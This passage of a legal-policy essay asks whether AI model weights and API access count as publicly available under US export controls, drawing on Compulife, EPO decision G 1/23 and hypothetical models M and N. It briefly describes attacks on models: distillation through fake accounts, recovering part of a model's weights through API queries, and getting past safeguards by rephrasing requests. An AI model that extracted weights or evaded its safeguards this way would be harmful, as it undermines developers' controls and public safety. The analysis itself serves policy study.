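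In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the trial judge's reasoning that nobody could misappropriate Compulife's quotes because they were public. The court said that a single quote was not a trade secret, but the database was, and at some point "taking enough of them must amount to misappropriation." Compulife had implicitly invited the public to look up as many quotes as they could by hand, the court reasoned, but a bot could collect far more than any person. The court did not decide whether Compulife's competitors had taken enough quotes or whether their method was improper, and sent the case back for new findings.

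The trial court then found the competitors liable for the scraping, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed that result in August 2024. Proskauer, a law firm, describes the quotes in the case as "admittedly publicly available."

Compulife supports the view that M's weights stay secret however many people use M. If free access to every quote did not make the database public, paid access to M's answers should not make its weights public either. The distillation campaigns also look worse than what Compulife's competitors did. Under the Florida law in the case, misrepresentation is an improper means of getting a trade secret, and using thousands of accounts under false names is clearly misrepresentation.

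But the copier ends up with something different in the two cases. Compulife's quotes came directly from its database. If the database held five million rates, a bot could copy all of them with five million queries. M's answers are not pieces of its weights, so a lab could collect 151 million answers without obtaining a single weight. The attack on babbage is closer to Compulife, because the researchers recovered part of the secret itself through queries. A lab that distilled M could only have taken some other secret, perhaps the methods of reasoning that M's owner had trained into it, and the owner would have to show that those methods were secret.

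The lab would also have a defence that the competitors did not raise. The federal statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from the improper means of learning a trade secret. A lab that paid for accounts in its own name could argue that it had only studied a product on the market. M's owner might still have a separate claim for breach of contract.

Trade-secret law also has a different purpose from export law. Compulife is about when a competitor has to pay for what it took. If Alibaba secretly obtained all of M's weights, M's owner would have an excellent case against it, but the weights would still be unavailable to everyone else.

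### A product that nobody could reproduce

G 1/23, a decision of the European Patent Office (2025), seems at first to help M's owner much more. An invention is patentable in Europe only if it is new compared with the "state of the art", which means everything available to the public before the application. Borealis challenged a patent that its rival Mitsui Chemicals held on a material for sealing solar cells. One question was whether ENGAGE 8400, a plastic already on sale, was part of the state of the art. Mitsui argued that it was not, because other chemists could not have reproduced it.

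The European Patent Office's highest judicial body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, rejected that argument in *G 0001/23* (2025). According to the headnote, a product on the market cannot be left out of the state of the art "for the sole reason" that a skilled person could not analyse and reproduce it. The Board pointed out that every manufacturer depends on materials it cannot make. A chemist buys a compound from a supplier, who makes it from simpler substances, and those ultimately come from oil, minerals or air, since nobody can create chemical elements from nothing. A rule that counted only reproducible materials would therefore exclude every material from the state of the art.

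M's owner could argue that M is in the same position as the plastic, because customers all over the world buy and use M, and under G 1/23 it shouldn't matter that they could not build it themselves. This is quite a good argument about M's service. It gives a reason to count what people can already do with M without first requiring proof that they can rebuild it.

The argument fails for M's weights because M's customers receive only its answers. The Board said that people must be able to "obtain and possess the physical product", and anyone who bought ENGAGE 8400 got a bag of it. The decision would fit better if M's owner sold phones containing an encrypted copy of the weights, because the buyers would then have the product without being able to read or reproduce it.

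The Board also distinguished between what skilled people can find out by analysing a product, which becomes part of the state of the art, and the manufacturer's secret methods for making it, which do not. For M, the public part would be its behaviour and test scores, and perhaps the size of its last layer if its API reveals as much as babbage's did. The weights and the method used to train them would remain secret.

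G 1/23 is even less suitable for the baseline question. Mitsui warned that products can change or disappear from the market. The Board replied that this made no difference because information that has become public stays public in law, and it cited an earlier case about a disclosure that was on the internet only briefly. The rule makes sense for patents, because a company should not be able to patent something merely because its original seller has gone out of business. But a foreigner can't use an API that its owner has switched off, and under the patent rule Fable's three days on sale before the June order would still count permanently.

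### When a possible copy should count

Neither case gives a good reason to treat M's weights as published merely because someone might someday reconstruct them. The EAR definition refers to material that a person "has" made available, and a possible copy is not yet available to anyone. Trade-secret law does consider what people could find out. Under the Florida statute in Compulife, information is not a secret if others can readily ascertain it by proper means. If any subscriber could calculate all of M's weights for a few thousand dollars without breaking M's terms, it would be hard to keep calling them secret. The attack on babbage fell far short of that, and OpenAI could change its API afterwards.

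For the baseline question, the possibility of copying M can matter, but how much depends on who might make the copy. A criminal with a laptop can't distil M, so for them M is only a service. A large foreign lab can distil it, and might match it without doing so. If the customer for N's weights is such a lab, refusing a licence may only delay it. The delay could still be worthwhile, since N's weights would save the lab the work and give it an exact copy of N instead of an imitation.

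The estimates of the lag suggest roughly how much time the government would gain by refusing an export. Suppose N came out in January and its owner applies in March to send the weights abroad. If open-weight models are four months behind, one should match N in May, so a refusal gains two months. If they are eight to ten months behind, as on the private benchmarks, a refusal gains six to eight. Two months could be enough for some purposes, such as the few weeks of work on government systems that an official gave as a reason for the June order.

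Once somebody publishes a model that matches N, the government no longer has to guess, because N's owner can cite weights that are already in circulation. Those weights count under the third part of NTIA's test however their developer produced them. They would count even if the developer had used fake accounts to distil N's own service, and in that case a competitor's copying would strengthen the owner's claim to a licence.

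## The case for and against counting API access

Until somebody publishes the weights of a model as good as N, N's owner can only cite API services like M as evidence of public availability. The argument for counting these services is that buyers can already use M. The argument against is that the government may be able to stop M's service but could never get N's weights back once they were released.

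### The argument for a capability test

N's owner can put its case in four steps:

1. Export controls exist to deny certain people a capability.
2. Wide API access already gives those people the capability.
3. Nobody can deny people what they already have.
4. So controlling weights with a comparable capability achieves nothing.

The claim about purpose fits how the US government has acted. Lee, Ramsden and Loring (2026) observed in *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability*, an article for the law firm Jones Walker, that in June 2026 the government treated "access to model capability", and not just chips, as a national security concern. Cremean (2026) likewise brings commercial AI under export law in *AI Export Controls*, partly because it can augment weapons systems.

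But besides letting the government deny a customer N's weights, a licence requirement lets it learn who the customer is and attach conditions, such as keeping the weights on servers that an auditor inspects, even if the customer already uses M. N's owner can reply that an auditor is useful only if the weights let the customer do something M doesn't, so the dispute is still about capability. This is correct, but N's owner must then specify which capability. If the government wants to prevent retraining, M's ability to answer questions well is irrelevant.

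A July 2026 essay in Lawfare argues that it is a fallacy to think denying rivals the best models keeps the United States ahead. If that is right, the government has less reason to restrict either M or N, and it matters less whether API access counts. But the essay is mainly about rivalry between countries, and a government that accepts its argument could still want to keep N from a terrorist group.

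The claim that API access reaches the people the government wants to stop is harder to defend. M may have 200 million accounts but none in the laboratory that worries officials. Providers can refuse customers because of their age or country, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts such rules among the things that determine who can use a model. N's owner can reply that refused customers get in anyway, as Chinese labs did through resellers. That is true of a patient buyer who wants millions of ordinary answers, but it is less convincing for a defence ministry, which is unlikely to enter its plans through a reseller's account.

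### Whether a filtered model is the same capability

M's customers use the model through filters and account checks, so they have only the capabilities that these let through. For example, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both came from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but Fable subscribers got the hacking abilities only if Fable's safeguards failed.

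For most uses, the filters make no difference. M drafts contracts equally well with or without a chemical weapons filter, so N's owner can fairly say that foreigners already have that capability. But no one would control N for its ability to draft contracts. The filters matter for the uses that worry the government, and only testing can show how much of that use they stop.

This puts N's owner in an awkward position, because its best evidence is a list of failures in M's safeguards, which M's owner can fix. Suppose N's owner shows in March that M will explain how to sabotage a water plant if a user rephrases the request often enough, and M's owner fixes the fault in April. N's owner then loses that part of its argument, but if the government granted the licence in March, the customer already has N's weights.

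Account checks restrict access by who the user is rather than by what they use the model for. M's owner might give a vetted hospital laboratory full answers about dangerous viruses and refuse those answers to everyone else. The laboratory's access would then be no evidence of what a stranger could get.

### Access that could end tomorrow

N's owner also assumes that people who can use M "have" its capability, but they don't have it in the way that someone has a downloaded file, because they can lose access. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on the afternoon of 12 June 2026, and its customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that night.

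But they kept the answers and programs that Fable had written for them. Fortune (2026) reported that they could still use Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable came back within three weeks. The government would have had to stop every provider of a comparable model to end foreign access to that level of ability, and it is unclear whether the law allows this. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS can already regulate remote access, its jurisdiction could extend to many activities that these controls have not historically covered.

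Whether revocable access counts as availability depends partly on how long the harm takes. Someone who wants one dangerous answer needs the model only for an afternoon, so access today is enough. A weapons programme that needs help for two years can't rely on revocable access in the same way. It also matters whether the government can reverse its own decision, because access that might end next month is a poor reason to do something irreversible.

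Even if the first three steps were true, the conclusion that controlling N achieves "nothing" would be too strong, because a customer with N's weights can retrain the model, run it unobserved and keep it. N's owner can make the weaker claim that controlling N achieves less because M exists. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes export officials as walking "a fine line between under-controlling and over-controlling". M's availability matters to that judgment because it can reduce the benefit of refusing a licence without changing the cost to N's owner. This weaker argument is sound, but it gives officials another factor to weigh rather than a rule to follow.

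### The argument for an item test

The opposing case also has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall weights after their release.
2. A provider can withdraw API access.
3. A restriction becomes pointless only when nobody can take the thing back.
4. So only released weights should count as public.

People who disagree about policy often agree that nobody can recall released weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) start from this point in *Beyond the Binary*, although they look for a middle path between open and closed models. Khawam (2026) also starts from it in a Lawfare article, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where somebody can stop a technology that has to pass through it. N's file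 passes through one when its owner is about to send it, and M's service passes through one with every request.

Solaiman and colleagues give a reason to qualify the point about recall: removing weights from hosting platforms can limit malicious actors' access, even though existing copies survive. Many people depend on hosts because running a large model is expensive. In early 2025 the recommended chips for DeepSeek V3 cost about $256,000, which would have bought about 230 billion tokens of output at the API price of $1.10 per million tokens. If hosts dropped an open-weight model of that size, most people would lose it in practice, but a foreign military could afford the chips to run it.

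A provider can withdraw API access, but the American government can't always force it to. If a French company runs the service, the company and the French government decide. For officials in Washington, a foreign API protected by the provider's government may be almost as permanent as a downloaded file. A supporter of the item test can answer that the French company may still go bankrupt or change its model, and that neither would affect customers who had downloaded the weights.

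The third step is the weakest, because a restriction can be pointless even when the alternative is not permanently available. If someone can cause a harm in an afternoon, and M will be served for another year, refusing to license N does nothing to prevent that harm this year. Under a pure item test, the government could still refuse, even though everyone could already use M, a stronger model. This would happen often, since *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones.

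A supporter of the test can reply that N's owner could still offer N as a service. The government would refuse only the file, which lets customers do things a service doesn't.

### Which developers an item test favours

That reply assumes N's owner can afford to run a worldwide service. M's owner has data centres and staff who watch for misuse, but a small laboratory may have a good model and few other resources. An item test would let M's owner sell access abroad while the laboratory waited for a licence.

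Critics have made a similar complaint about Anthropic, which sells access to Claude. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of opposing a ban while wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. According to an industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026), open weights let an organisation use a cheaper model for routine work and save the most advanced ones for hard problems, an option customers would lose without them. Microsoft has an interest in this too, because it rents out computers on which customers can run such models.

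The favouritism is real, but it isn't enough reason to reject the item test, because safety rules often favour the makers of safer products. The critics also need to show that the weights file is no more dangerous than the API service.

The EAR exempt published material, so their item test would also favour companies that give weights away over those that sell copies to chosen customers. Developers would then have a reason to publish early or to welcome a leak.

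Released weights can also bring an advantage under other rules. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were exempt from the Trump administration's new safety guidelines for frontier models. Tech Policy Press objects to such exemptions. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says their developers should still face requirements to reduce risk.

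### Counting only what safeguards let through

Officials could combine the two tests by counting M only for the uses its safeguards do not block. For each harm they want to prevent, testers with the skill, money and time of a likely attacker would try to get the necessary help from M's public service. Other testers would see what the same attacker could do with N's weights after retraining. Only what the attacker could do with N's weights but not with M's service would count against N's owner.

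Solaiman and colleagues provide the most detailed basis for such a test, although they wrote about release decisions and not export law. They separate availability from accessibility, as Hugging Face did in its comment to NTIA, and divide access into three areas:

- Resourcing covers the chips and money that people need to run the model.
- Technical usability covers interfaces, the skill required, and rules about who may use the model.
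- Utility covers features such as the languages the model handles and how much text it can take in.

The 2025 paper compared two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, with two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that similar considerations applied to all four. For example, customers could fine-tune any of them. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) had treated API access and downloadable weights as separate levels of release, but the 2025 paper adds that a model's level of release does not determine what people can do with it. An official who followed the later paper would ask who can use a model, for what, and at what cost, rather than just whether it is available.

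Other proposals favour looking at particular models and safeguards. Mishcon de Reya wants regulation to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. An article in Just Security on open-source AI recommends judging models one by one, arguing that blanket export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check users' identities. The International Center for Law & Economics wants policymakers to pay more attention to the points where people interact with AI, such as APIs, identity systems and monitoring tools. None of these proposals is a legal test of availability, but an official who accepted them would find it hard to ignore M's service or assume that its safeguards work.

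The test would require a lot of evidence. Officials would need results for every harm, and would have to repeat the work because, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, the models behind an API can change without notice. They should also use ordinary accounts so that M's owner can't treat them differently from the public. If officials publish the requests that got past M's safeguards, they help attackers, but if they keep those requests secret, N's owner can't check why it lost.

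### Discounting access that a provider can end

Alternatively, officials could count everything M does but give it less weight if its owner is likely to cut an attacker off. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of keeping access each month, independent of other months. The chance of keeping it for *n* months is 0.9^*n*, which is 53% for six months and 28% for a year. M would count almost fully towards a scam that takes a day, but much less towards a weapons project that takes a year.

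The result depends heavily on the attacker's chance of keeping access each month. If that chance were 99%, the attacker would have an 89% chance of keeping access for the whole year. Officials would have to estimate the monthly chance from how often M's owner detects misuse, how quickly banned users return, and whether anyone has the legal power to order a shutdown.

Monitoring should reduce M's weight only if somebody acts on what it finds. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a provider's interventions can be ineffective, that heavy traffic makes them expensive, and that competition pushes providers to put fewer obstacles in users' way. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse. Even if that is true, the reduction should depend on what M's owner actually does about misuse.

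A government could also abuse this test by threatening to close M, which could make M's service look temporary and so weaken N's application, even if the government never closed M. A fair discount would count only a power that the government legally has and has shown it will use. The June order is some evidence that the government is willing to use such a power, but the order was brief and its legality is unsettled, so it supports only a small discount.

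### Different tests for different purposes

The law could also use a separate test for each decision. An item test would decide whether M's weights are public. Officials considering a licence for N would ask what people can already do with M. They would judge M's answers by their content.

The EAR arguably control some AI outputs already. An article in Just Security argues that information needed to develop or make a controlled item is controlled "technology" whether a person or an AI model wrote it. It says a detailed plan of a missile guidance system poses the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked document.

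The think tank American Action Forum suggests that lawmakers instead restrict core models, and perhaps uses that threaten national security, but allow low-risk commercial applications. This would restrict M's weights but allow a tax app built on M. M's general API is harder to classify because customers can use it for almost anything, so officials would still need to examine its safeguards.

Two other writings give a reason for dividing the rules this way. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post from July 2026, compares AI with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have duties for the decisions they control. N's owner controls whether the weights leave, and M's owner controls whom it serves, so on this view the law should impose different duties on them. The law article *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of "differential openness" to replace the single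 division between open and closed models.

Constitutional law may limit how complicated these tests can be. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also published by Lawfare, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still describe restrictions on open release and on API access as administrative prior restraints, where an official decides in advance whether someone may communicate something.

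American courts distrust prior restraints and want licensing officials to have clear standards and short deadlines. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to stop a film. If similar rules applied to weights, they would favour an item test for deciding who needs a licence, because an official can find out in an hour whether anyone may download N. Testing M's safeguards harm by harm could take months, and estimating how long access will last leaves a lot to the official's discretion. Evidence about safeguards and the duration of access fits better in the decision to grant or refuse a licence, though a short deadline would limit how much of it officials could gather at that stage too.

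### M, N and a blocked country

Suppose the owner of model N wants to send its weights to a customer in Vietnam. Anyone there can use another model, M, through its API, and no open-weight model matches N. M's owner might later shut M down everywhere, or block only Vietnam.

| Test | M's weights | N's weights while Vietnam has M | If M shuts down | If M's owner blocks Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
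| Capability test | Public | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed for Vietnam, but not for countries that still have M |
| Item test | Not public | Licence needed | No change | No change |
| Counting only what safeguards let through | Not public, because the weights would also allow the blocked uses | Officials consider only what N adds to M's filtered service | They consider everything N makes possible | The same, except for what people in Vietnam can still get from M |
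| Discounting revocable access | Probably not public | M counts a lot for quick harms and less for slow ones | M counts for nothing | M counts only as far as people get round the block |
| Different tests for different purposes | Not public | Licence needed, but M may be a reason to grant it | Licence needed, and M is no longer a reason | Licence needed, and M is a much weaker reason |

The item test requires the least evidence. An official checks whether the public can download the file and reads the terms that come with it. For a capability test, officials would have to compare M with N and show that the people they want to stop can use M. Account records from M's owner would help only partly, because they don't list a reseller's customers by name.

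Those hidden customers also make it hard to judge what a block achieves. A well-funded Vietnamese laboratory might keep using M through a reseller, while an ordinary user might give up. Some of the people who lost access could be people the US government would like to help. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls open-weight models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism, and a provider can't take back a model they have downloaded. The block would end M's availability to most people in Vietnam, but officials might be wrong to assume it had done so for the laboratory that made them hesitate over N.

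If M shut down, there would be less doubt about who could use it, but a customer who already had N's weights might then hold the most capable model in the country. Before granting the licence, officials could ask whether they would still grant it if M shut down the next day. If not, N's owner could offer the customer an API instead.
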